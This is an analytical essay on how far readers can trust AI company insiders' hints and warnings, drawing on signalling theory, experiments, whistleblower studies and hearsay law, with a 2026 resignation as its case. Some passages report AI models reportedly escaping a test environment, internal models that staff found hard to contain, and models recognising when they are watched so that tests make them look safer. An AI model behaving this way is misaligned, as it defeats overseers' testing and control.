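"Incredible" covers a range of model quality four times as wide as "decent" does. Employees are always tempted to exaggerate, so the stronger word has to imply a large enough jump in quality to deter employees whose model doesn't merit it, and a large jump requires a wide range. A reader who hears the most excited message learns only that the model is somewhere in roughly the top half.

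As b grows, the ranges become fewer and coarser. With two ranges, w + (w + 4b) = 1, so the width of the lower range, w, falls to zero when b reaches 0.25. Every employee then uses the strongest word, and the reader learns nothing. The last column of the table gives the reader's typical error (the standard deviation of the truth around what the reader believes) when the employee conveys as much as possible.

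| Exaggeration wanted (b) | Most messages a reader can believe | Range of the most excited message | Reader's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.74 to 1 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.47 to 1 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 to 1 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 to 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.29 |

A reader with no information has a typical error of 0.29. With a bias b of 0.05, cheap talk cuts this error by more than half, so a mildly biased employee is well worth listening to. The reader allows for the bias and is right on average, so the bias doesn't help the employee. It only removes detail that both of them would have liked to share.

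Real readers are easier to fool than the model's readers. Some people in January 2025 clearly didn't discount the hints enough, and no reader knows exactly how much an employee wants to exaggerate, which depends on things like shareholdings. Vagueness alone doesn't prove that someone is exaggerating, because employees are also vague for reasons outside the model. A confidentiality agreement may forbid them from sharing a test score, and a vague post protects their record if they turn out to be wrong.

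The same reasoning applies to warnings. A well-meaning safety researcher may want the public to be a little more frightened than the evidence justifies, perhaps to offset what he sees as complacency. He would then use "terrifying" for dangers of widely varying severity, just as employees use "incredible" for models of widely varying ability.

### Hints that turned out to have something behind them

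On 5 July 2026 Altman wrote that he was about as amazed by his child putting two words together for the first time as by "GPT-5.6 discovering new math". OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to a limited group nine days earlier. Satyen K. Bordoloi, a columnist for the technology site Sify, complained that Altman had attached no paper, report or equations. Bordoloi argued that such posts follow a pattern of hinting at something miraculous or terrifying shortly before a launch, and that the publicity attracts investors.

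"New math" could mean anything from a small improvement to a known bound to a new branch of the subject. Bordoloi insisted that GPT-5.6 had not invented new foundations, but he accepted that it had solved open problems by combining known tools in ways people hadn't tried. So he and Altman may have agreed on the facts and disagreed only about how large an advance the phrase should suggest.

There was real progress behind the post. In May, OpenAI had announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, about the 80-year-old unit distance problem, and mathematicians had checked the result. By late November, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A reader who had dismissed Altman's post as hype would have been wrong about where AI was heading.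 But in July, the May result, which came with a proof, was far better evidence of that than Altman's joking post.

The OpenAI employee's August post about Codex is similar. Astra did exist, and the public was using it by October, but people who studied the post for a date learned nothing useful. Axios describes how such rumours spread. They often begin with an account called "leo", which has more than 34,000 followers and a good record as a leaker. An account called "Chubby", with more than 130,000, then repeats the rumour, and writers, investors and company founders add their guesses. By the time most people see it, several accounts appear to agree, although they may all be repeating the same post.

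Cheap talk can be true, but it is weak evidence because the author would probably have posted something similar anyway. Suppose a company's staff post excited hints before 90% of its major advances and 70% of its minor ones. A reader who starts with a 20% chance that the next model is a major advance should raise it only to about 24% after seeing hints. Silence would be more informative because the staff hint at most advances, and it should lower the reader's estimate to about 8%.

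Some of the September 2026 warnings were just as hard to use. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that, hours before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's vice president of research, Aidan Clark, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he was "honestly not sure". His seniority makes the post more interesting than most, and so does "for the first time", which a person can say only once. But readers can't tell what he had seen, or whether anything in particular had changed his mind.

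Drake Thomas, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of surviving. Writing this cost him nothing, because nobody can offer him that trade, so it is cheap talk rather than a costly signal. He may well have meant it, but a colleague who didn't could have written the same sentence without losing any equity.

### When free talk is still worth believing

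An insider's free statement carries more weight in some circumstances, and a reader can look for them one at a time.

#### Shared interests

Sally's word was enough for Rayco when they wanted the same thing. An employee advising a close friend is in much the same position, but someone posting to thousands of possible investors is not.

Even a biased speaker can often be trusted to make comparisons. In an example that Wolitzky takes from work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two products, a buyer will buy one at most, and the seller doesn't care which. The buyer can't trust the seller's praise, but can believe a statement about which product is better, since lying about that would only make a sale less likely. The comparison raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds. Similarly, an employee who wants readers to be excited about everything the company makes has little reason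 to lie about whether its new model is better at mathematics or at writing. His comparison is less trustworthy if he has a favourite, for instance because one of the two is his own project.

#### A reputation that the speaker can lose

A regular poster has a reason to be honest if the expected damage to his reputation is greater than what he gains from a false hint:

chance of exposure × value of the reputation > gain from one false hint

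Suppose a false hint brings 1 unit of attention and the poster's reputation is worth 20. If readers have a 50% chance of catching a false claim, the expected loss is 10, so the poster is better off being honest. If the hint is so vague that the chance is only 2%, the expected loss is 0.4, which is less than the gain. Vague hints are therefore low-risk even for a poster with a lot to lose. The leaker "leo" is useful because followers can compare the account's leaks with what companies later release. The anonymous accounts of January 2025 had little reputation as insiders to lose.

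#### Statements against the employer's interest

When Brown wrote that OpenAI had not achieved superintelligence, he made his employer sound less impressive than the rumours did, which people trying to promote a company seldom do. Jiang describes similar reasoning in Morgan and Stocken's model of stock analysts, where investors don't know whether an analyst shares their interests or wants to push up the price. They can believe bad news, because an analyst who wanted a higher price would not invent it, but they can't fully believe good news.

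Altman's denial deserves a little less credit than Brown's, because Altman also had to avoid disappointing customers at the next launch. Among the September warnings, Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan meets this condition better than his general alarm about AI.

#### Several independent speakers

Wolitzky shows that two biased speakers can sometimes reveal what neither could alone. If the listener responds to conflicting answers by doing something both speakers dislike, each does best by telling the truth as long as the other does. A journalist who interviews two employees separately and drops the story if their accounts conflict does something similar.

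This fails if the speakers agree on a story beforehand or rely on the same source. According to Ruthenis, one of the anonymous accounts in January 2025 suggested that another was its source, so a reader who counted both as evidence was counting the same rumour twice.

#### Details that readers can soon check

In July 2025 the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei boasted on X that an experimental model, which nobody outside the company could use, had performed at gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. The AI engineer Tim Kellogg wrote in *Bluesky Thread* (2025) that readers couldn't verify anything Wei said, then added that Wei had posted the model's work on some of the problems. Any good mathematician could check whether those solutions were right, but not whether the model had produced them without help. Wei also wrote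 that GPT-5 was coming soon and that nothing with this level of mathematical ability would come out for several months, both of which readers could test by waiting.

Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from an older tradition of models in which speakers can withhold facts but can't lie about them, because others can verify what they reveal. Silence is revealing in those models because a company with an excellent test score publishes it, so readers assume that silent companies did worse. The best of the silent companies then has a reason to publish too, and then so does the next best. An employee who calls a model astonishing but won't give its score invites the same suspicion, though less strongly, because a confidentiality agreement may be stopping him.

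Instead of relying on hints, readers can sometimes find checkable details in job adverts, which companies publish to fill posts rather than to impress followers. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) gives the example of an advert for a camera software engineer, which suggests a device with a camera. An advert can't show how good an unreleased model is, but it is a better guide to a company's product plans than most teasers.

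### The November 2026 report from inside two companies

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people told Mills that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and were difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

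The sources risked nothing by saying any of this except being identified, a risk every anonymous insider takes. The report is still far better evidence than the anonymous posts of January 2025, because the journalist had a reputation to protect, knew who her sources were, and could ask how they knew what they told her. The sources also couldn't gain followers by talking to her.

Mills's two dozen sources are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Mills describes them as people familiar with the internal debates, some of them outside the two companies, and doesn't say how many worked at each. Colleagues who read the same test results can make the same mistakes, and worried people are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees, so two dozen people are enough to show that such a debate exists but not how many of their colleagues agree.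 Having sources at two rival companies helps somewhat, because their staff mostly see different models.

Some of the claims went against the companies' interests more than others. The claim that a company has far more powerful models in reserve flatters it, particularly five days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The claim that it can't safely sell them is unflattering, because investors had just paid for future sales, and an employee with shares had a financial reason to keep quiet about anything that might delay them. The complaint about executives is even harder to explain as promotion. If their word is the only evidence, the sources are therefore more credible about whether the models can be controlled than about how powerful they are.

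Readers have more than employees' word, though, for how powerful the internal models were. The Riemann proof came from an unreleased model, and Mills notes that an unreleased OpenAI model had helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. The public can check such results, which make it very likely that the companies' internal models were ahead of their public ones.

The public evidence on control was thinner but supported the same conclusion. OpenAI had itself disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. In September Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, had given a more precise reason for concern than most of his colleagues, whose warnings are called "pretty vague" in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026). Selsam wrote that models were getting so good at recognising when they were being watched that tests would increasingly make them look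 safer than they were. Other researchers can investigate that claim on models they have access to.

In the replies that Mills printed, neither company denied that its staff were worried. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. These replies are also cheap talk, but either company had good reason to deny the story if it could do so truthfully.

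Readers can be fairly sure that people at both companies were seriously arguing about whether to release the strongest models. They have much less reason to accept that nobody could contain those models, because the report named no model, described no failed test in detail and gave no date by which anyone could prove the sources wrong. Outsiders would have learned more about containment from one published test, with the model's name and the number of times it escaped, than from the concerns of another two dozen employees.

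## Testing whether cost tracks truth

A sacrifice can show that a speaker is sincere, but not that the claim is accurate. Researchers have studied how cost relates to truth in animals, students playing games for money, and employees who reported fraud. Most of this work concerns people who know the facts and only have to decide whether to be honest about them, so it is an imperfect guide to warnings about AI.

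### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Google fired the engineer Blake Lemoine in July 2022. He had spent months testing LaMDA, a chatbot that the public could not yet use, and had concluded that it was sentient. When managers rejected this conclusion, he took his story to the *Washington Post* and published an edited transcript of his conversations with LaMDA. He knew he was risking his job, because a few days before the article appeared he had written in the title of a post that he might soon be fired.

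Few people accused Lemoine of lying, but most thought he was wrong. Google said it had reviewed his claims extensively and found them "wholly unfounded". Outside researchers mostly agreed. LaMDA had learned to continue conversations from human writing, so it would have produced fluent sentences about its feelings whether or not it had any. The transcript was therefore weak evidence of feelings, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, and Lemoine's firing did not make it stronger.

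The general question has become more respectable since then. In *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers thought the models of the time were probably not conscious but took seriously the possibility that their successors would be. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues compared existing systems with the main scientific theories of consciousness and found no strong candidates, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one. In 2024 Anthropic hired a researcher to work on the welfare of AI systems. None of this supports Lemoine's claim that LaMDA in particular was sentient. There is no agreed test for sentience, so his claim has been neither proven nor refuted.

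The conclusions of people who examined Lemoine's evidence were a better guide to whether he was right than his dismissal was. Google's reviewers had the same access to LaMDA and reached the opposite conclusion. They had a reason to side with their employer, but researchers elsewhere, who could read the transcript, did not.

### What biologists learned about honest signals

Biologists have argued about cost and honesty since 1975, when Amotz Zahavi proposed that animals' signals are reliable because they are costly. Under this Handicap Principle, a peacock's tail proves his quality because only a strong bird could survive with such a burden. If the tail cost nothing, weak birds would grow one too. Many popular accounts of costly signalling, including some about human behaviour, repeat this reasoning.

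Penn and Számadó (2019) argue in *The Handicap Principle* that biologists should abandon the principle. They conclude that the cost honest signallers bear is neither necessary nor sufficient to keep them honest. They also point out that Alan Grafen's 1990 model, which many researchers believed had proved Zahavi right, relies on a different condition. It requires that a bigger display cost a weak male more than it costs a strong one, which is essentially Spence's condition. Natural selection then favours males who display efficiently, not males who waste as much as they can.

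Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, worked out the general case mathematically. An invented example shows how their result works. Suppose that z worms are worth 10z − z² to a chick, so that it would do best with 5 worms, but its parent has other chicks to feed and would rather give it 3. If the chick has to spend 4 units of energy on begging for each worm, its net benefit is:

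10z − z² − 4z

The chick's net gain is 8 for two worms, 9 for three and 8 for four, so it begs for three, which is what the parent wants to give. A hungrier chick, to which z worms are worth 14z − z², would beg for five. The parent can therefore tell how hungry each chick is from how much it begs.

The less hungry chick spends 12 units of energy begging for its three worms. Suppose every chick that begs also gets a fixed bonus of 12 units, perhaps because begging keeps it warm. The honest chick then breaks even, and with a bonus of 15 it gains 3. Neither bonus changes how many worms the chick begs for, because the bonus is the same for any number. The 4 units it spends per worm keep the chick honest, whether the total it spends, after the bonus, is high, zero or negative.

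A reader shouldn't rank insiders' credibility by how much they gave up, because a large loss may not have deterred a liar and an honest insider may not need to lose anything. For example, an employee who would receive an award for a correct report and face prosecution for a false one could be very credible even if the report earns them money.

The biological result only partly applies to insiders' statements, though. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues note that a male need not know his own quality for his display to reveal it. Sickness makes a peacock grow a poorer tail, so the tail depends directly on his health, which is what females want to know. An insider's warning depends on what the insider believes about a system, and someone who has misunderstood a test result faces the same consequences for publishing it as someone who has understood it. Readers of a resignation letter therefore can't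 assume, as biologists can, that an honest signal is accurate.

### Paying to be believed in the laboratory

de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), in *Money talks?*, tested whether people who pay to back up their words are more truthful. They recruited 220 students in Amsterdam and paired senders with receivers for 45 rounds. In each round a computer showed the sender a random number between 0 and 10. The sender could tell the receiver anything about it for free, and could also "burn money" by destroying some of his or her own points while the receiver watched. The receiver then chose a number. Receivers earned most by matching the true number, while senders earned most if the receiver's choice was too high by 1, 2 or 4, depending on the session.

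This is the situation of the employee who wants readers to be somewhat more excited than the facts justify. When senders wanted to exaggerate by only 1, the correlation between their free messages and the truth was 0.92 in the last 20 rounds, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would mean the messages were useless. It fell to 0.61 when senders wanted to exaggerate by 2, and to 0.33 when they wanted to exaggerate by 4. Receivers still learned more than the standard theory of cheap talk predicts, probably because many people dislike lying. But that dislike was weaker when interests diverged more. The researchers' estimate of it was about a third lower when senders wanted to exaggerate by 2 than when they wanted to exaggerate by 1.

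Senders burned money mainly when they had a high number and a message alone was no longer enough, since anyone could claim a 10. The table shows results from the last 20 rounds. Its four right-hand columns are estimates for messages above 9.

| Exaggeration senders wanted | Senders who burned money when the number was above 7.5 | Average exaggeration, nothing burned | Average exaggeration, 2 points burned | Receivers' discount, nothing burned | Receivers' discount, 2 points burned |
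|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 38% | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 42% | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

Senders who burned money exaggerated less, and receivers were right to trust them more. Burning 2 points removed about two thirds of the exaggeration when the conflict of interest was small, but made little difference when it was large. With a large conflict, a sender had to burn about 10 points to reduce exaggeration from 4.8 to 3.3. Burned money was also only a modest clue to any one sender's honesty, since the estimates explain between 10% and 14% of the variation in how much senders exaggerated.

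The signal worked because, on average, senders with numbers above 7.5 earned more when they burned money than when they didn't, while those with lower numbers earned less. Senders with low numbers weren't charged more to bluff, but they had less to gain from making the receiver choose a very high number.

De Haan and colleagues also ran a version in which 40 of the students could communicate only by burning money for the first 20 rounds. The students burned roughly 1 point for each unit of the true number, so they understood how to use the signal. Once the researchers allowed free messages, the students almost stopped burning money. When insiders' interests are close to the audience's, the fact that they have sacrificed nothing is therefore no reason to doubt them, because people who expect to be believed have no reason to make a sacrifice.

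The sender in this game always knew the true number, so an honest sender was always accurate, whereas an honest insider can be wrong.

### Making bluffs unprofitable

*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) tested the biologists' result on 196 students in Budapest. A computer assigned each signaller high or low quality. The signaller chose one of two meaningless symbols, and a receiver who saw only the symbol decided whether to hand over a prize worth 1,200 forints (a few dollars). Receivers won the same amount if they gave the prize to a high-quality signaller or refused it to a low-quality one.

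The researchers varied how much more one symbol cost than the other. In the version meant to produce honesty, the expensive symbol cost low-quality signallers 1,500 forints more than the cheap one, a difference larger than the prize, but cost high-quality signallers only 200 more. In another version the expensive symbol cost everyone 1,500 more, and in a third the two symbols cost the same. They separately varied the price that high-quality signallers paid for the expensive symbol. Some paid 100 forints, some got it free and some received 100 forints for using it.

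Signals were honest 71% of the time when bluffing was unprofitable only for low-quality signallers, 56% when everyone paid the same extra cost, and 49%, no better than chance, when there was no extra cost. The price to high-quality signallers made no statistically significant difference. Signals were honest 60% of the time when these signallers paid, 57% when they signalled for free, and 59% when they made a profit.

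This result supports the theory, but it is a weak test of whether a large sacrifice makes a signal more reliable. The highest price was a twelfth of the prize, whereas Kokotajlo put most of his family's wealth at risk. The experiment does show that people can signal honestly while making a small profit, which the Handicap Principle rules out.

Receivers used the signals less well than they could have, because they did not sufficiently distrust people who sent the cheap symbol. By the last rounds of the version that worked, about 65% of high-quality signallers and fewer than 10% of low-quality ones were sending the expensive symbol. Receivers gave the prize to 80% of the people who sent the expensive symbol, but also to 36% of those who sent the cheap one, and made the right decision only 58% of the time overall.

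### Does protection produce false reports?

Whistleblower laws make speaking out less risky for liars as well as honest people. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could accuse the company of wrongdoing and then call the dismissal retaliation. The danger is greatest when the law protects anyone who claims to believe their accusation.

*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which employees could report their employers and prosecutors decided whether to investigate. Protection that depended only on the employee's stated belief led to more true reports but also more false ones. The false reports made prosecutors less willing to investigate, so employers had less reason to behave well. Making protection depend on the facts reduced these problems.

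Evidence from real workplaces is more encouraging. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in American unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. After the increases, employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator, which found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, so at least some employees had presumably been afraid to report real hazards.

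A rise in violations doesn't show that the average complaint was as accurate as before. If 100 complaints had led to 50 violations and 120 complaints led to 58, inspectors would have found more violations even though the proportion of accurate complaints fell from 50% to 48%. A regulator who can send an inspector would still benefit from the extra complaints, but they would be less useful to a newspaper reader who can't tell which complaints are accurate.

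### Who reports fraud, and do rewards attract liars?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each case. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, more than the media (13%), auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). Employees have an advantage because they come across the evidence in their normal work.

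In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was public, the employee reported being fired, resigning under pressure or losing responsibilities. The sample was small, at 17 people according to a later study, but they fared much worse than the AI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter.

Money also affected whether employees exposed fraud. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company on the government's behalf for defrauding it, and pays that person 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. These lawsuits are most common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. In a draft of the same paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) concluded that rewards help expose fraud without increasing the number of frivolous lawsuits.

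These figures don't measure how often employees' accusations are true. The researchers started from lawsuits that had survived review by a judge and, in most cases, led to a settlement of at least $3 million. They deliberately removed weak cases, so an employee who made a baseless accusation would not normally appear in the data. A study of how often whistleblowers are right would have to start from their accusations rather than from lawsuits.

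*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examined 5,138 lawsuits that whistleblowers filed under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012. Fewer than 30% ended in a settlement, although all the whistleblowers could hope for a reward. An earlier draft (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) treated a similar figure as a sign that rewards might encourage meritless accusations. But the figure alone doesn't show that rewards lower the success rate, because people who expect no reward may do no better.

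The 2021 version has a better test. In 1994, 2002 and 2007, decisions by three appeals courts raised the potential reward for whistleblowers, but only in those courts' own regions. Whistleblowers there then filed 6.9% more lawsuits. The proportion of lawsuits that ended in a settlement rose by 3%, whereas it should have fallen if the additional lawsuits had been mostly baseless. For example, if 280 of 1,000 lawsuits had previously settled, adding 69 baseless ones would have lowered the proportion from 28% to 26%. The Justice Department also investigated for 36.5% longer and joined 3.2% more of the cases, which suggests that its lawyers found the accusations worth pursuing.

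Besides raising rewards, the 1994 decision reduced the Justice Department's power to block settlements in cases it had not joined, which could have made settlements more common whatever the quality of the accusations. Dey and colleagues mention that it could also have led the department to join more cases to monitor such settlements. Their results are therefore good evidence that higher rewards did not bring a large increase in false reports, but weaker evidence that they improved the average report. Spagnolo and Nyreröd reviewed the wider research on reward programmes in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* and called it "rather encouraging".

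On average, whistleblowers in these cases made no financial sacrifice. Dey and colleagues estimate that speaking out reduced their income by about $6,500 a year in the long run but brought an expected reward of about $140,000. It would take more than 21 years for the lost income to exceed the reward. Although the average reward was large, most of the lawsuits failed and brought the whistleblowers nothing. Someone with a baseless accusation could expect much less than $140,000, and this difference plays the same role as the chick's cost per worm.

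Neither study directly tested whether the people who risked most were right most often. The closest test is a comparison by rank, because senior managers usually have more to lose and also see more of the evidence. In the lawsuits for which Dey and colleagues had court documents, 33% of those filed by senior managers ended in a settlement, compared with 28% for middle managers and 25% for ordinary employees. This pattern would fit the idea that people who risk more are right more often, but it disappears at publicly traded companies, where the figures were 17%, 32% and 24%. Senior managers filed only about 4% of employees' lawsuits, so neither set of figures is reliable.

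### How far fraud resembles a forecast of catastrophe

Even in fraud cases, the outcome doesn't always show whether the accusation was true. Dyck and colleagues call their cases "alleged" frauds because all of them ended without a verdict and companies almost never admitted wrongdoing when they settled. An innocent company may pay to end bad publicity, and a whistleblower with a true story may lose for lack of documents. Still, each case concerns past events that left invoices, emails and witnesses, so investigators can usually get fairly close to the truth.

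Some statements by AI insiders are about facts that can be checked. If an employee says that managers hid a failed safety test, a court could order the company to produce the results. The employee probably saw the result or spoke to someone who had, so an honest mistake is unlikely. The evidence from fraud cases is a reasonable guide to such accusations. An employee who makes one at some personal risk is usually worth investigating, even if fewer than a third of such accusations end in a payment.

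A claim about what a current model can do is harder to judge. Suppose an employee says that a model can escape from the company's test environment. Outsiders could check this by repeating the test, but they would need access to the model, and competent researchers might disagree about whether an incident counts as an escape. The employee's honesty matters less in such a case than the quality of the test.

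Coxon's warning of extinction is a forecast, and almost nothing that made the fraud studies informative applies to it. No records of the event exist. No agency can reward people whose forecasts of extinction turn out to be right, so nothing favours accurate forecasters in the way that the False Claims Act favours people with good evidence. Working at an AI company helps someone see what the newest models can do, but it doesn't obviously help with the other questions the forecast depends on, such as how governments will react and whether researchers elsewhere will find a solution.

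Insiders may still be better forecasters than outsiders, because they see new models months before the public does and know which safety methods have failed. Someone who had used the strongest internal models in early 2026 would have been less surprised than most people by what AI did to mathematics that autumn. But this is a reason to listen to all insiders, including those who are not worried, regardless of how much they gave up.

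### Why listeners trust people who lose by speaking

Costs also affect whether people believe a statement, which is separate from whether it is true. Listeners are more convinced by speakers who argue against their own interest. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, presented arguments about the courts as the views of a convicted criminal. He was much more persuasive when he argued for giving the courts more power than when he argued for giving them less.

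According to *Causal Inferences about Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (Eagly, Wood and Chaiken, 1978), listeners form an expectation of what a speaker will say from his background and the audience he is trying to please. They attribute what he says to bias if they expected it, but if he says the opposite, they assume that the facts compelled him to and change their own opinions more. *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky, 2017) tested corrections of the false rumour that Barack Obama's health law would set up "death panels". The correction worked best when it came from a Republican politician, who might have been expected to spread the rumour.

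The listeners' reasoning is sensible and close to the argument for believing a stock analyst who gives bad news about a company. But the experiments measured only how much opinions changed. The researchers chose the messages and assigned them to speakers, so attributing the argument for stronger courts to a criminal did not make it better informed. An insider who gives up shares can likewise expect to be more persuasive whether or not the warning is correct.

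Lemoine's case shows that the advantage has limits. His sacrifice was public and he spoke against his employer's wishes, yet he seems to have convinced hardly any experts. They could read his evidence, and people who can judge the evidence themselves have less need to rely on the speaker's motives.

### What the view counts can show

Coxon's post spread much further than earlier posts by insiders who resigned with similar warnings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reported on 10 September, two days after the resignation, that it had passed 100 million views, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's 2024 post. Even fewer people saw the post by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril".

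The numbers don't establish that people paid attention to Coxon because he had given up his shares. Nobody has counted how many of the 100 million knew about the shares, and Lichtenberg's article, which is entirely about why the post spread, doesn't mention them. Expertise doesn't explain why Coxon got more attention than Leike, who was much more senior.

There are several other possible explanations. In July, two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a test environment, and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter had followed. A third Anthropic colleague, the safety researcher Joe Benton, joined Hubinger and Marks in publicly supporting Coxon and called his account "broadly accurate". Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", which also gave newspapers a political story.

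The public had also turned against the industry for reasons unrelated to extinction. Lichtenberg reports that opposition to data centers became a majority view in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. Sharma resigned just as opinion was changing, and Leike resigned before there was much opposition. The three cases differ in so many ways that a reader can't work out how much any one difference contributed.

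An audience can also grow because it is already large. Lichtenberg describes an information cascade, in which people stop relying on their own judgment because so many others appear to have made up their minds. For example, each reader of a warning might privately form an opinion that has a 70% chance of being right, and see who has already shared the post. The first two readers find it convincing and share it. The third has doubts, but two people apparently found it convincing, which outweighs one person's doubts, so the third shares it too. Every later reader who has doubts is in the same position and also shares it.

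The millions of later shares add no information, because they no longer depend on what the people sharing privately thought. If true and false warnings are equally common, the first two readers will both be right 49% of the time and both be wrong 9% of the time. When they agree, they are therefore wrong about 16% of the time, and the chance of error is still 16% after 100 million people have shared the warning. If 100 readers had judged the warning separately and then compared their judgments, the majority would almost never have been wrong.

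## Working out how far to change one's mind

Readers who want to judge a warning for themselves, rather than follow the crowd, can take it in five steps:

1. Split the statement into separate claims.
2. Ask which of the claims the speaker's sacrifice supports.
3. For each claim, estimate how likely the speaker was to make this statement if the claim is true, and how likely if it is false.
4. Use the two estimates to update the probability of the claim.
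5. Look for evidence that does not depend on the speaker.

Only the fourth step is mechanical. Coxon's resignation is useful for practising the other steps because he made several kinds of claim at once and answered questions about them the next day.

### Splitting Coxon's warning into claims

*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces in full the seven-post thread in which Coxon resigned. He claims that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, that the danger is real, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are acting irresponsibly. Any of these three claims could be true without the others, though they are easy to conflate. For instance, a company could be careless with a technology that turns out to be harmless.

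The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) makes a similar distinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He thinks Coxon, after about three years at the two companies, can say what people there commonly think. But whether AI could wipe out humanity also depends on how the wider world works, including how people fight wars, and Marcus sees little reason to think AI researchers know much about that. He adds that Coxon has not explained how the extinction would happen. These are fair points, but Marcus's own confident forecast that AI won't kill everyone by 2030 depends on the same questions.

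The claim about irresponsibility needs to be divided further. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about the future because a company under pressure to race will "have to cut corners". His charge against Anthropic is therefore that it joined the race at all. Anthropic's strategy is mostly public, so readers can judge that charge without relying on him.

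| Claim | How well placed Coxon was to know | What giving up his shares adds |
|---|---|---|
| Many people building AI fear that it could kill everyone | Well placed, after three years among them | Evidence that he shares the fear, but little about his colleagues |
| The danger is real | Partly: he saw internal models, but much depends on matters outside his work | Only as much as his sincere opinion is worth |
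| Anthropic has already skipped safety steps | Fairly well placed, but for only a few months | Nothing, because he did not claim it |
| Joining the race is irresponsible | No better placed than other informed people | Evidence that he means it |

Coxon's critics disputed that he had spent even a few months at Anthropic. paddo repeats a report that he joined only in July, while Marcus says that people have spread false figures, possibly from an inaccurate AI-generated profile. The length of his time there affects what he could have seen, but it matters much less for his claims about what people at Anthropic believe, since Hubinger and Marks, who still work there, confirmed those claims.

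### How courts divide up a confession

American courts face a similar problem when a witness wants to repeat what someone else said out of court. They usually exclude such statements, known as hearsay, because the original speaker was not under oath and the other side cannot cross-examine him. One exception, Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, covers statements against the speaker's interest when the speaker is unavailable to testify. As reproduced by Lewis & Clark Law School, the rule says a court may admit a statement that a reasonable person would have made only if he "believed it to be true", because the statement went strongly against his financial interests or exposed him to legal liability.

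The hearsay exception for statements against interest uses the same reasoning as costly signals, and in both cases the reasoning only supports conclusions about what the speaker believed. When a confession is used in a criminal case, the exception also requires corroborating circumstances that clearly show the statement is trustworthy.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994) settled how much of a statement the exception covers in federal courts. A deputy sheriff had stopped Reginald Harris and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in his rental car. Harris admitted transporting it but told a federal agent that it belonged to a man named Williamson. He also said he planned to leave the drugs in a dumpster, but took that back when the agent prepared to act on it. Harris refused to testify at Williamson's trial, so the judge let the agent repeat his account, and the jury convicted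 Williamson.

The justices sent the case back to the lower court. Justice O'Connor wrote that confessing to one thing does not make the rest of a story more believable, since an effective way to lie is "to mix falsehood with truth". When Harris said he knew about the cocaine in the suitcase, he gave up his only possible defence. Blaming Williamson did him little harm and might have earned him a shorter sentence. The lower court therefore had to examine his remarks one by one. Some states are less strict. North Carolina courts, for example, also admit harmless remarks that are "integral" to the incriminating one, according to the UNC School of Government's *Statement Against Interest [Rule 804(b)(3)]*.

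Readers of resignation letters would do well to follow the federal version. Coxon's thread predicted that AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything", and giving up his shares does not make that prediction more accurate. His most credible remark may be the one he made to Mills, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, because it weakened his own case and someone trying to manufacture a scandal would have left it out.

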